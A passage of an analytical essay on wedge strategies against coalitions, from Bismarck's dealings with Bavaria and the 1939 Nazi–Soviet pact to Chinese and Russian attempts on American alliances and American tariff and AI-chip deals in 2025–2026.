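Paying Ludwig did nothing to win over the Bavarian parliament, which nearly rejected the treaties three days after Wilhelm had become emperor. The treaties needed 100 votes and got 102, because 32 members of the mostly hostile Patriots' Party voted for them. Bismarck said he had counted on a margin of one vote at most, and gave some of the credit to the latest news from the front. Nepomuk Sepp, a Patriot who spoke for the treaties, argued that if Bavaria had stayed out of the war, the others would have made peace at its expense. He said its dynasty would then have been deposed like the Guelphs of Hanover, whose fortune was about to supplement Ludwig's income.

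Prussia kept up the payments but would not rescue King Ludwig. When he needed another 6 million marks in 1886, Bismarck told him that nobody would lend it unless he stopped building, and advised him to take the matter to his parliament. A few weeks later, Bismarck raised no objection when the Bavarian ministers moved to replace Ludwig with a regent.

### Foresight, arms and old quarrels

Bismarck seems to have had a general idea of which favours Prussia could grant with little sacrifice, and to have offered them when an occasion arose. Some of his moves look planned. He visited Napoleon months before the war with Austria, and he kept the French drafts until he had a use for them. But he could not have counted on Benedetti to put such proposals in writing, and he turned to *The Times* only after a quiet hint had failed. He learned Ludwig's terms from Werthern only eight days before he drafted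 the letter.

Bismarck's knowledge of the other courts helped him do this. Werthern had been in Munich since 1867 and knew what the king wanted and who the king wanted to keep uninformed. The attaché in Paris helped Bismarck judge how seriously to take a French threat.

Prussia's victories mattered more than its deals. Napoleon III gained nothing only because the war of 1866 ended so quickly. In a longer war, France could have intervened, and Bismarck would have had to turn his hints into concessions or face a second enemy. The southern states joined the Confederation only after Prussia, with their troops fighting alongside its own, had beaten France at Sedan.

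Bismarck's opponents were also divided before he offered them anything. By the mid-1860s Russia resented Austria, Italy was waiting to seize Venetia, and France was on bad terms with Austria. Britain sympathised with Austria but stayed out of the war of 1866. In a letter that March, reproduced in *Bismarck's Diplomatic and Military Gamble through British Eyes*, the British foreign secretary, Clarendon, wrote that Austria would be right to fight and asked what could possibly justify a war by Prussia. Bismarck had no coalition to break up, and small or vague offers were enough to stop one from forming.

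## Rewards and threats against alliances: Germany in 1939, China and Russia since 2013

Napoleon and Bismarck combined offers with military pressure, so it is hard to tell whether the offers or the pressure divided their opponents. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter rely on offers. In what he calls selective accommodation, a state makes concessions to one opponent while staying firm towards the others. Expansionist states use it to break up coalitions against them, and defenders use it to isolate an aggressor.

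Pressure is riskier because it can drive the target closer to its allies. In the earlier stag hunt, where joint resistance pays 10 and staying out pays 6, a member resists if it is at least 60 percent sure of its partner. A side payment of 2 for staying out raises that threshold to 80 percent. But if bullying convinces the member that life under the leader would be worth only 3, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A threat to punish only those who resist alone can still divide a coalition if the target believes it will be safe once it gives in, though a state that has just been bullied has less reason to believe this.

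### When an offer is likely to work

*The Power to Divide*, Crawford's later book on alliance diplomacy around the two world wars, describes a bidding war for the target between the state trying to split the alliance (the divider) and the target's other possible partners. The target compares what they offer and how far it can trust them.

A state trying to divide an alliance sacrifices least when it offers diplomatic support for something the target wants, or concessions on its own secondary interests. Giving up a primary interest is the largest sacrifice, and states rarely make it for this purpose. Any concession can also look like weakness and invite further demands.

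A state therefore needs a strong reason to bid, such as a target whose choice could decide whether the main enemy fights or who wins. It must also have what Crawford calls reward power, meaning control over something the target values. Germany in 1939 and the United States in the 1970s could both offer land that others owned or held.

Crawford expects offers to succeed more often when the divider asks for little in return. In *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, a study for the American defence research organisation CNA, Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022) explain that it is easier for a target to stay neutral than to change sides, and easier for a divider to reinforce a position the target already holds than to change it. The divider's own allies can also obstruct an offer, for example if they own what the target wants.

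The theory predicts that the target will compare the bids, but it does not explain which of the other bidders will offer more, or why. Crawford acknowledges this gap and adds that the target's domestic politics may also affect the outcome.

### Britain's offer to Italy and Germany's to the Soviet Union

Crawford's 2011 article compares a failed attempt to divide opponents with a successful one. In the failed attempt, Britain tried to keep Italy from allying with Germany in the late 1930s. In April 1938 it agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia if Italy withdrew its troops from the Spanish Civil War. Mussolini already controlled Ethiopia, so the agreement gave him approval but no new territory. He also wanted Tunisia and Corsica, but they belonged to France, Britain's closest ally, which would not give them up.

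Italy signed a military alliance with Germany in May 1939. It stayed out of the war that September, but British concessions may not have been the reason, because Italy was badly unprepared. Until Italy declared war on 10 June 1940, the British believed that Italian policy would suit their strategic needs, according to *Italy Through the Looking Glass*, a thesis on British policy. By then Germany was defeating France, and Mussolini could hope to take by force what Britain had been unable to offer him.

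In the summer of 1939, Britain and France were negotiating an alliance with the Soviet Union when Germany made a rival offer.

| | Britain and France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked of the Soviet Union | To help fight Germany if it attacked Poland or certain other countries | To stay out of the war |
| What they offered | Help against a German attack | Eastern Poland, and a free hand in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Bessarabia |
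| Who would bear the cost | The three allies, who might have to fight at once | The countries between Germany and the Soviet Union |

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939, with the territorial terms in a secret protocol. Britain and France could not match those terms, because Britain had promised in March to support Poland's independence and their proposed alliance with the Soviet Union was meant to protect the countries that Germany was offering to divide. The Soviet Union also wanted the right to send troops through Poland to meet a German attack, but Poland refused. Napoleon had a similar advantage over the coalition in 1805, when he offered Hanover to Prussia.

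This kind of outbidding is a general problem for coalitions that defend existing borders. The leader can offer territory it hopes to conquer, while the coalition would have to take that territory from its own members or from states it has promised to protect. Coalition members can offer money or military help, but the target often values these less than land, and military help may come with an obligation to fight.

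The German case fits Crawford's conditions well. According to *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939*, a chapter on the pact, the Soviet Union was still uncommitted, and Germany only wanted it to stay that way. Italy, Germany's one formal military ally, had little at stake in the bargain and favoured a compromise with Moscow anyway.

According to the chapter, Hitler thought that if Britain and France came to Poland's aid, Germany could win only with Soviet neutrality, which would weaken their blockade. He also thought that the shock of the pact would probably make them abandon Poland. The pact kept the Soviet Union out of the coalition, but he was wrong about Britain and France, which declared war on 3 September.

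The Soviet Union got its territory within about a year, but Germany kept its promise not to attack for less than two years. Its invasion in June 1941 is an extreme example of the commitment problem.

The Italian and Soviet cases differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which condition mattered most. A third case supports the idea that small requests are easier to grant. In 1940 Britain, working with the United States, offered Spain economic aid for staying out of the war. Spain's government sympathised with Germany but was desperately short of money, and it never joined the war. Wallsh and colleagues count this as a success for Britain, which had asked Spain only to remain out of the war.

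### Why states use threats anyway

In *To Coerce or Reward?*, Izumikawa (2013) argues that history contains too many exceptions to the claim that rewards work better than coercion. In his theory, states trying to split an alliance usually prefer to offer rewards. They turn to coercion when the target's close ties to the main enemy pose a grave threat and they have too little to offer to break those ties.

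Izumikawa's main evidence is American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration kept up an economic embargo on China, which then had to ask for more help from the Soviet Union while the Soviets were struggling to meet demand at home. He argues that the resulting friction contributed to the later split. The embargo worked by making China a more expensive ally for the Soviet Union, so it did not require China to trust the United States. But the open split came years later and had other causes, including ideology, so it is hard to say how much the embargo contributed.

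*Accommodation or Coercion*, a dissertation on China's alliance policy, similarly argues that China relies mainly on accommodation when it has strong leverage over a target, and mainly on coercion when its leverage is weak and the target cooperates closely with China's adversary on security.

Pressure can also fail after a promising start. In 1905 Germany challenged France's claims in Morocco to show that Britain would not help France, its new partner. The French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered Germany direct talks. Germany refused and insisted on an international conference, which alarmed the British. Before the conference met, France won support with side payments to Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain, and the outcome favored France. Germany might have divided its opponents if it had accepted France's offer.

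China made a similar miscalculation in 1954. It shelled an island held by Taiwan's government to show the United States how dangerous a defence treaty with Taiwan would be. American leaders worried more about looking unreliable to their other allies and signed the treaty. Unlike the embargo of 1953, both attempts challenged an ally to show that it would stand by its partner.

The United States combined the two methods with Egypt in the 1970s. It refused to help Egypt recover the Sinai from Israel while Egypt remained a Soviet client. After Egypt lost the 1973 war, the United States arranged an Israeli withdrawal and gave Egypt generous aid. The Soviet Union could supply weapons but not get the Sinai back. It and Syria tried to keep Egypt on their side with threats and punishments, but these only strengthened Egypt's belief that it would do better elsewhere. Wallsh and colleagues attribute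 the American success to the reward, although years of refusal may have made Egypt readier to accept it.

### Six attempts on American alliances

The CNA study covers six recent attempts by China and Russia to weaken American alliances. Besides rewards and coercion, it covers subversion, which means interfering in a country's domestic politics to change its foreign policy.

| Attempt | Rewards | Pressure or interference | Study's verdict |
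|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Germany, 2014–18 | Talks about Ukraine | Disinformation, cyberattacks and help for fringe parties | Failure |
| Russia and Greece, 2018–19 | Little | Bribery and paid protests, according to Greece | Failure |
| Russia and Turkey, 2016–19 | Political support and an air-defence system | Little | Success |
| China and South Korea, 2013–17 | Closer ties and hopes of help with North Korea | Boycotts and limits on trade and tourism | Mixed |
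| China and Australia, 2016–21 | Little beyond existing trade | Political interference, then tariffs | Failure, with blowback |
| China and the Philippines, 2016–21 | $24 billion in promised aid and investment | Harassment in the South China Sea | Mixed |

Wallsh and colleagues count a case as blowback only if pressure led the target to strengthen its alliance. Some of their verdicts are debatable. For example, they call the South Korean case a failure in its chapter title but a mixed result in their table.

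#### The deal with Turkey

Turkey belongs to NATO, which makes decisions by consensus, so a government that can influence Turkey may be able to obstruct the whole alliance. By 2016 the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, had several grievances against the United States, which was arming Kurdish fighters in Syria whom Turkey considered terrorists and had withdrawn its Patriot air-defence missiles from Turkey in 2015. In July 2016 part of the Turkish army attempted a coup. Western governments criticised the arrests that followed, but Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, telephoned Erdogan the day after the coup attempt to condemn it. Erdogan called this "a psychological boost".

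A year later Russia offered to sell Turkey its S-400 air-defence system. In response, the United States offered Turkey its Patriot system and warned that Turkey could not have both the S-400 and the American F-35 fighter. Turkey bought two S-400 batteries for $2.5 billion. The United States expelled it from the F-35 programme, cancelling the sale of 100 aircraft, and later imposed sanctions on it.

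So Russia could cause a dispute between Turkey and its ally without paying Turkey. It made money by selling Turkey missiles that the United States would punish it for buying. The offer was credible because Russia had the missiles and was willing to deliver them, and Turkey could accept without leaving NATO.

The division was also limited. Turkey kept supporting Ukraine, refused to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea, and backed opponents of Russia's partners in Syria and Libya. It is unclear whether Russia or Turkey first proposed the sale, or how far Russia meant it to divide the alliance. The study assumes that China and Russia generally want to weaken American alliances, but it does not establish the motive for each policy.

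#### Rewards that missed what the target most wanted

Russia's approach to Germany worked for a few months. When the Ukraine crisis began in 2014, Chancellor Angela Merkel wanted a negotiated settlement. Putin spoke to her almost daily and accepted a German proposal for a fact-finding mission and a contact group. Merkel resisted early American calls for sanctions. But Russia annexed Crimea in March and supported separatists in eastern Ukraine, and in July the separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner. Merkel then helped unite the EU behind much tougher sanctions.

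Putin could not give Merkel what she wanted without giving up some of his aims in Ukraine. After talks failed, Russia tried to weaken her at home. In January 2016 its media spread a false story that migrants had kidnapped and raped a Russian-German girl. German authorities exposed this and other interference. Germany kept the sanctions and later led a NATO battalion in Lithuania.

China had a similar problem in South Korea. President Park Geun-hye met Xi Jinping six times in her first three years, and in 2014 Xi became the first Chinese president to visit South Korea before North Korea. That summer the American commander in South Korea proposed deploying THAAD, an American missile-defence system that China saw as a threat to its security. Park's government avoided the subject for a year and a half.

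In January 2016, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. China would not support the firm response that Park wanted, and Xi reportedly refused to speak to her for weeks. In July she agreed to the deployment. China then restricted South Korean entertainment and discouraged tourism to South Korea. It also forced Lotte, which had provided the site, to close about 90 percent of its stores in China by April 2017.

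Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, paused the deployment but resumed it after another North Korean missile test. In October 2017 his government said it was not considering more THAAD systems and would not join an American missile-defence network or a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. China ended the dispute the next day. It failed to stop the deployment but gained some limits on future cooperation. It also lost goodwill in South Korea, where the share of people who considered China a reliable partner fell from 33 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2019.

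The Philippines gave China an easier opportunity. Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 and announced a "separation" from the United States within months. He wanted money for infrastructure, and said he would keep quiet about the disputed South China Sea if China built a railway. China promised $24 billion in aid and investment and lifted a ban on Philippine fruit. But Chinese ships continued to harass Philippine vessels. In 2019, a Chinese ship rammed a fishing boat and left 22 people in the water.

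In February 2020 Duterte gave 180 days' notice that he would end the agreement that lets American forces operate in the Philippines. China could have used this period to show restraint. Within days, a Chinese warship aimed its weapons radar at a Philippine ship. China then opened two research stations on disputed islets and created new administrative districts in the area. Duterte suspended the termination in June and fully restored the agreement a year later. Philippine officials cited developments in the South China Sea, although the armed forces and the public also favoured the alliance.

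Wallsh and colleagues suggest that China may have doubted Duterte was serious, or may have cared more about the disputed waters than about the alliance. If the second explanation is right, China was unwilling to meet the Philippines' reservation price. China's money was not enough because the two countries also disagreed about territory.

#### Pressure that brought allies closer

Greece had been one of Russia's friendlier partners in NATO. Its prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, opposed sanctions on Russia, and in 2015 he explored a $10 billion loan from Russia. Russia did not seriously consider it because of the cost. Three years later, Greece agreed to let its northern neighbour join NATO under the name North Macedonia. According to the Greek government, Russia tried to stop the agreement by bribing officials and funding protests. Greece expelled two Russian diplomats, ratified the agreement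 and expanded its military cooperation with the United States. Wallsh and colleagues do not claim that the interference caused that expansion, which also followed an improvement in Russia's relations with Turkey, Greece's rival.

Australia is the clearest case of these tactics backfiring. In 2016 a Chinese political donor cancelled a promised gift of A$400,000 to the Labor Party after its defence spokesman supported naval patrols in the South China Sea. A Labor senator then publicly repeated China's position. After this and other scandals, Australia passed laws against foreign interference and banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. In April 2020 Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China imposed tariffs of 80 percent on Australian barley and up to 200 percent on Australian wine, and stopped ministerial contacts.

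In September 2021 Australia joined the United States and Britain in AUKUS, a security partnership that would help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia had other reasons to join, including China's military build-up, but the tariffs made China look more threatening and gave Australia little reason to expect China to reward compliance.

The United States also refused to let China deal with the two allies separately. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated American policy in the region, said in 2021 that Washington would not improve its relations with China while China was coercing Australia. The allies of 1814 made a similar promise when they agreed not to negotiate separately with France.

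#### Can the study tell rewards from threats?

In the five cases where China or Russia used pressure or subversion, three attempts failed and two had mixed results. The only clear success, in a sixth case, relied on rewards. Adding Germany in 1905, China in 1954 and the United States in the 1970s brings the total to nine cases with two clear successes, both of which ended with rewards that the target badly wanted.

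Wallsh and colleagues conclude that reward power largely explains the outcomes. They rate it high in the Turkish and Egyptian cases, medium in the Philippines, and low in Germany and South Korea. But they partly base these ratings on what the divider proved willing to give. They rate Russia's reward power over Germany low because Putin proved unwilling to settle the conflict in Ukraine, which is also why his offer failed. A fairer test would rate each divider's reward power before the outcome was known.

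The comparison is also biased against pressure. If Izumikawa is right, states use pressure mostly when they have little to offer, and the targets in those cases would have been hard to win over by any means. Its poor record might therefore be due to the difficulty of the cases as well as the weakness of the method.

### Separate dealings since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed most of Europe closer to the United States, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. Turkey withheld its consent to Sweden's entry until January 2024, and the United States approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey within days of receiving that consent. Turkey used its veto to get a reward from its own ally without giving up its Russian S-400 missiles.

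Russia continued to treat some European countries better than others, especially over gas. In April 2022 it cut off Poland and Bulgaria for refusing to pay in roubles. That August it began sending Hungary more gas than their contract required. EU sanctions need every member's consent, so Russia could have stopped them by winning over one government. Hungary obtained an exemption from the EU's oil embargo and held up €50 billion in aid to Ukraine for several weeks, but it repeatedly let the main sanctions continue. In December 2025 the EU used an emergency power, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep Russian central-bank assets frozen, so one government could no longer end the freeze.

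China faced a higher threshold when it tried to stop EU tariffs on its electric cars in 2024. It needed at least 15 of the 27 members, with 65 percent of the EU's population, to vote against them. It opened trade investigations into brandy, which mainly affected France, and pork, which particularly affected Spain. After visiting China that September, Spain's prime minister called on the EU to reconsider, and Spain abstained. Five countries voted against the tariffs, ten voted for them and twelve abstained, so the tariffs went ahead. Days later China imposed provisional measures on European brandy. China's threats may have moved some votes, but abstentions did not count toward the threshold.

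China's earlier gains in Asia mostly shrank. Duterte's successor gave American forces access to four more Philippine bases in 2023, and South Korea agreed that year to consult the United States and Japan on common threats. China lifted its tariffs on Australian barley in 2023 and on wine in 2024. Australia welcomed the trade, but the tariffs had left it distrustful of China, and it stayed in AUKUS.

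### Coalitions that never formed

Most of this evidence comes from attempts that researchers could see. Threats, tariffs and missile sales are reported in the news, but a government that decides not to join a coalition may leave no record of why. Wallsh and colleagues looked only at countries that already had defence treaties with the United States, which makes the cases easier to compare but leaves out countries that might have become American allies if China or Russia had offered them less. A study limited to the European alliances that existed in 1870 would likewise have missed Bismarck's greatest success, because Austria and France never formed a coalition for him to break.

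*Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024), a working paper, covers aid from major powers to their rivals' allies between 1960 and 2010. It includes years in which they gave little or none, to avoid studying only known attempts to split alliances. Aid tended to be higher when an ally's political positions were further from those of its main protector. This fits the argument that rivals wait for a quarrel before making an offer, since aid to a loyal ally might only strengthen the opposing side.

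The finding also makes it harder to judge how well rewards work. If states make offers mainly to allies that are already drifting away, some of those allies would have left without an offer. Turkey had fallen out with the United States before Russia offered it missiles, and Duterte had turned against Washington before China promised him money. The working paper does not show how much difference the offers made, because it studies when rivals give aid, not whether the aid divides allies. It also assumes that all such aid is at least partly an attempt to divide, although some of it may have had nothing to do with the alliance.

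Yin and Papa point out in *Designing Wedge Strategies* (2025) that scholars often study how China and Russia challenge American interests but have largely overlooked American wedge strategies. Their article examines American choices after the invasion of Ukraine and in the Indo-Pacific, including the difficulty of dealing with looser groupings such as BRICS, whose members have no common defence treaty to break.

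Influence that builds slowly is especially easy to miss. Long before 2014, Russia had offered German companies contracts and given positions in its energy industry to former chancellor Gerhard Schröder, whose government had approved the Nord Stream gas pipeline shortly before he left office. The CNA study treats these efforts as background and begins its assessment with the Ukraine crisis. But German business and energy interests were among the reasons Merkel was initially cautious about sanctions, so some of Russia's influence may have come from deals made years before anyone tried to form a coalition against it.

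## Separate American deals on tariffs, security and chips, 2025–2026

The United States, whose alliances China and Russia had tried to weaken, made separate tariff deals with its own partners in 2025 and 2026, and with some of them it also made deals on advanced chips and defence. These partners had not formed a coalition, but they all wanted lower tariffs. Together they could have put heavy pressure on Washington, since Canada, Mexico and the European Union alone bought about half of American goods exports in 2024.

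On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced a tariff of 10 percent on most imports, with higher rates for several dozen partners. A week later, after share and bond prices had fallen, he suspended the higher rates for 90 days for every partner except China, which had retaliated. China's rate rose to 145 percent. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that countries that did not retaliate would be rewarded.

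The April pause worked like the stag hunt's penalty for resisting alone. A government that retaliated by itself could expect China's treatment, while one that waited paid 10 percent and got a chance to negotiate. These were the main deals that followed:

| Partner and date | Rate threatened or imposed | Agreed rate | What the partner promised | What else the United States promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
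| Britain, 8 May 2025 | 10% | 10% | Quotas for American beef and ethanol | 100,000 British cars a year at 10% instead of 27.5% |
| Vietnam, 2 July 2025 | 46% | 20% | Duty-free entry for American goods | Little |
| Japan, 22 July 2025 | 25% | 15% | $550 billion of investment in the United States | Car tariffs of 15% instead of 27.5% |
| European Union, 27 July 2025 | 30% | 15% | $750 billion of energy purchases, $600 billion of investment, no tariffs on American industrial goods | A 15% cap on cars, medicines and chips |
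| South Korea, 30 July 2025 | 25% | 15% | $350 billion of investment | Car tariffs of 15% instead of 25% |
| Switzerland, 14 November 2025 | 39% | 15% | $200 billion of investment by its companies | A 15% cap on medicines |
| Taiwan, 15 January 2026 | 32%, later 20% | 15% | $250 billion of investment by its companies, and as much in credit guarantees | Relief from chip tariffs for companies building factories in the United States |

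Trump's side payments were mostly relief from tariffs he had just announced, whereas Napoleon and Bismarck gave away other people's land. Most European goods had faced American tariffs of only a few percent before 2025, so the EU accepted a large increase to avoid a larger one.

Some of the promises made in return were also weak. The EU cannot order private companies to invest in America, and buying the promised $750 billion of energy over three years would have meant roughly tripling its purchases. Japan's promise has more force, because the United States may raise tariffs on Japan again if it declines to fund a project.

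### What the courts changed

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for most of these tariffs did not authorise them. The Levy Institute's *The US Supreme Court Rules and Future Prospects of Trump's Tariff Gambit* estimates that the tariffs imposed under that law made up about 70 percent of the American tariff structure. Four days after the ruling, Trump put a 10 percent duty on imports under a different law. That law generally allows such duties for only 150 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026).

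The court in effect replaced discriminatory offers with a uniform one. For five months, partners that had promised hundreds of billions of dollars faced the same general duty as those that had promised nothing.

The deals survived the ruling, probably for two reasons. The ruling did not affect the separate tariffs on particular industries, such as cars and steel, and the Hudson Institute's *Supreme Court Shuts Down Trump Tariffs* notes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had negotiated preferential treatment on those. Trump had also made clear that he would rebuild the country-by-country rates, so a government that abandoned its deal in March might have faced a higher rate than its competitors by the autumn.

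On 25 November 2026, the US administration proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners that it accused of building too many factories and flooding the world with cheap goods. According to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), the headline rates run from 20 to 40 percent, but partners with deals get lower caps. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and the EU would pay 15 percent. Vietnam would pay 20 percent if it completes its agreement and 35 percent if it does not; for India, the rates would be 17 and 25 percent. China would pay 20 percent while its truce with Washington lasts and 40 percent if the truce collapses. The tariffs cannot take effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027.

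The new legal basis still allows different rates for different partners, but it makes threats slower. American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime* expects Trump to be largely unable to change the rates once he has set them, whereas the emergency law let him change them at will. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After the Supreme Court Ruling, What Is Next for Trump's Tariffs?* argues that the ruling's most important consequence may lie outside trade, because it should limit the use of tariffs to punish countries over unrelated disputes.

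The United States kept making demands of its partners after they had signed deals. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korea back to 25 percent because its parliament had not yet passed the necessary law. That summer the European Commission fined Google more than $1 billion, and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, warned that this could undermine the EU's deal. PPAI's *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker Summer 2026 Update* (2026) records that Trump then announced plans for a trade investigation. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) cites a count of more than 50 changes to American tariffs in Trump's second term.

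Partners also have reason to doubt American promises because a court could overturn what a president has agreed. Daily Sabah's *US top court tariff ruling adds fresh uncertainty to global trade* reports that experts expect partners to allow for this risk.

### Why no joint retaliation formed

Of the large trading partners, only China and Canada put substantial tariffs on American goods in 2025. EU members approved retaliation in April and again in July, when the list covered €93 billion of trade, but both times the EU suspended the measures before they took effect.

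Dependence on American protection is one explanation, and some of the people involved gave it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the July deal partly by saying that it concerned security and Ukraine as well as trade. Japan and South Korea rely on the American troops they host. But Switzerland, which is neutral and has no American guarantee, did not retaliate against a 39 percent tariff, while Canada, which shares its air defence with the United States, retaliated against the tariffs it faced.

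Fear of getting a worse deal than a competitor fits more of the cases. A tariff hurts an exporter less if its rivals pay the same one. Japan's 15 percent car rate began in mid-September 2025 and South Korea's only in November, so for about six weeks Korean carmakers paid 25 percent, or $3,000 more on a $30,000 car than their Japanese competitors. Each deal thus imposed an externality on countries that had no deal. Japan, the EU and South Korea all settled within nine days of each other in July, although Trump's 1 August deadline would have hurried them anyway.

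Differences in exposure to the American market do not fully explain who retaliated. Canada did, even though it sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, while the EU, which sends only about a fifth, did not. Exposure did make it harder for EU members to agree on which American goods to tax. After Trump threatened a 200 percent tariff on European wine and spirits, France, Italy and Ireland pressed the EU to drop American whiskey from its tariff list, and it did.

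Governments also doubted that retaliation would help them. The EU sells far more goods to America than it buys, so it would have run out of imports to tax first, and its own consumers would have paid part of the cost of its tariffs. The treatment of China and Canada, the two countries that did retaliate, gave others little reason to follow. The American tariff on Chinese goods had gone up to 145 percent, and the general rate on Canadian goods was on its way to 35 percent. A joint response might have made retaliation more worthwhile, but no government could count on the others to join one, and the first to act would have drawn Trump's attention.

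These explanations reinforce each other, and the cases differ in too many ways to rank the explanations with confidence. Security seems to matter most for Europe, Japan and South Korea, while competition for equal treatment also explains the Swiss case.

Europe was more united when Trump threatened several countries at once. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10 percent tariff on eight European countries, to rise to 25 percent in June, unless the United States could buy Greenland from Denmark. The eight issued a joint statement the next day, the EU discussed reviving its retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving the tariff deal. Trump dropped the threat on 21 January, saying he had agreed on a framework with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. American shares had fallen sharply the day before, so it is unclear how much European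 unity contributed. Still, the pattern matches Cason and Mui's experiment, in which exploiting everyone at once provoked more joint resistance.

### China, Canada and Carney's speech

China could retaliate effectively because it controls most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. It began to restrict exports of them in April 2025. China and the United States cut their tariffs on each other in May, but quarrelled again in October when China extended the restrictions. At the end of that month they agreed on a truce, under which China suspended the new controls and the United States halved one of its tariffs.

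China did not make huge investment pledges as Japan and South Korea did, and it did not get low tariffs. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) puts the total rate on some Chinese goods at 45 percent under the November proposal, three times Japan's cap. Greer has proposed a broad exemption for $30 billion of Chinese goods. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

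Canada had no comparable leverage that it was willing to use. It imposed tariffs on about C$60 billion of American goods in March 2025, then removed most of them in September while talks continued. Trump broke off the talks the following month over a television advertisement. Most Canadian goods still entered the United States duty-free under the North American trade agreement, and Canada risked losing that access if it retaliated further.

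In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, made a separate deal with China in Beijing. Canada would let in 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a tariff of about 6 percent, and China would cut its tariffs on Canadian canola. Canada had previously matched the 100 percent American tariff on such cars, so the deal was also a small success for Chinese selective accommodation.

Four days later, on 20 January, Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers negotiate from weakness when they deal with a hegemon only one by one. They accept what it offers, he argued, and compete with each other to be "the most accommodating". Middle powers lack the markets and armies that let great powers act alone, so he called on them to act together. He wanted different coalitions for different problems, not one large bloc. His examples included a link between the EU and the Pacific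 trade pact, buyers' clubs for critical minerals, and cooperation on AI among democracies that might otherwise have to choose between the great powers and the largest technology companies.

A leader making sequential offers relies on the competition that Carney described, and the rush for a 15 percent tariff in July 2025 fits Carney's account well. *The New Era of Bilateral Transactionalism* (2026), an essay in The Globalist, adds that any state negotiating alone with a much stronger one will struggle to get what it wants, and that small states stand to lose the most.

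His remedy is harder to carry out. Flexible coalitions are easy to join because they require little of their members, but for the same reason they may not hold when a member has to give up a good offer from Washington. After the speech, governments mostly pursued diversification. The EU had signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur three days before it, and concluded one with India a week after it. Such agreements raise a member's reservation price by making the American market less essential, though they do not punish anyone.

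Canada itself faced tariffs for its independence. Within days of the speech, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff if Canada went ahead with a wider deal with China. In July 2026 he announced 50 percent tariffs on certain Canadian goods, which Dorsey's *Announced Section 301 Tariffs* lists as due to start on 19 August. Brazil, whose talks with Washington also stalled, likewise responded alone, threatening retaliation over the November proposals for new duties on its sugar and aircraft.

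### Chips and access to AI

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. This lets it offer other countries permission to buy them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and a few others could buy almost nothing. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, and negotiated with governments individually.

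The Gulf states benefited first. The United Arab Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. When Trump visited in May 2025, the two countries announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would have let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would have gone to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion and later raised this to nearly $1 trillion.

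Washington supplied chips more slowly than it had promised. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of what the May plan had set aside for it in a single year.

Unlike land, chips are a side payment that the United States can cut off, because AI companies need new chips every few years and Washington can refuse the next licence. The buyer therefore has a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain, but also a reason to look for other suppliers, which limits how far the United States can push.

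The Gulf states were not part of any coalition against the United States. The administration said it supported the sales because these customers would otherwise buy from the Chinese company Huawei and build on Chinese technology. This was a wedge strategy aimed at China that also brought a large commercial profit.

The United States also bargained with China over chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. It allowed them again in July, a decision American officials linked to the supply of rare earths. In December Trump agreed to let China buy the stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. China, a rival that could hurt the United States, thus obtained concessions on technology, as several friendly countries had.

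AI cooperation can also become a bargaining tool between allies. Britain and the United States signed an agreement on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing in September 2025. The United States suspended it three months later because of disputes over food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies.

The United States also depends on Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips that American AI companies need. The administration's November 2026 proposal exempts semiconductors and some other high-tech goods from both places, according to Marketplace. Thompson Coburn's *Emerging Tariff Framework Post Section 122* (2026) also describes tariff relief for Taiwanese car parts and aircraft components, backdated to 1 May. Partners that supply something the leader cannot easily replace can get better terms even when they bargain alone.

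### The NATO meeting in Kraków

On 1 October 2026 Politico reported that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, was planning a meeting in Poland, without Britain, France or the Baltic states, on the future of NATO. The invited countries were Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland, Germany and the Netherlands. They had already met Colby twice, first in Bergen, Norway, in June, and called themselves the Bergen Group.

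The meeting took place in Kraków on 3 November. *NATO 3.0 is taking shape* (Olech, 2026) reports that Denmark had joined by then. Romania is to follow soon, and the Baltic states in 2027.

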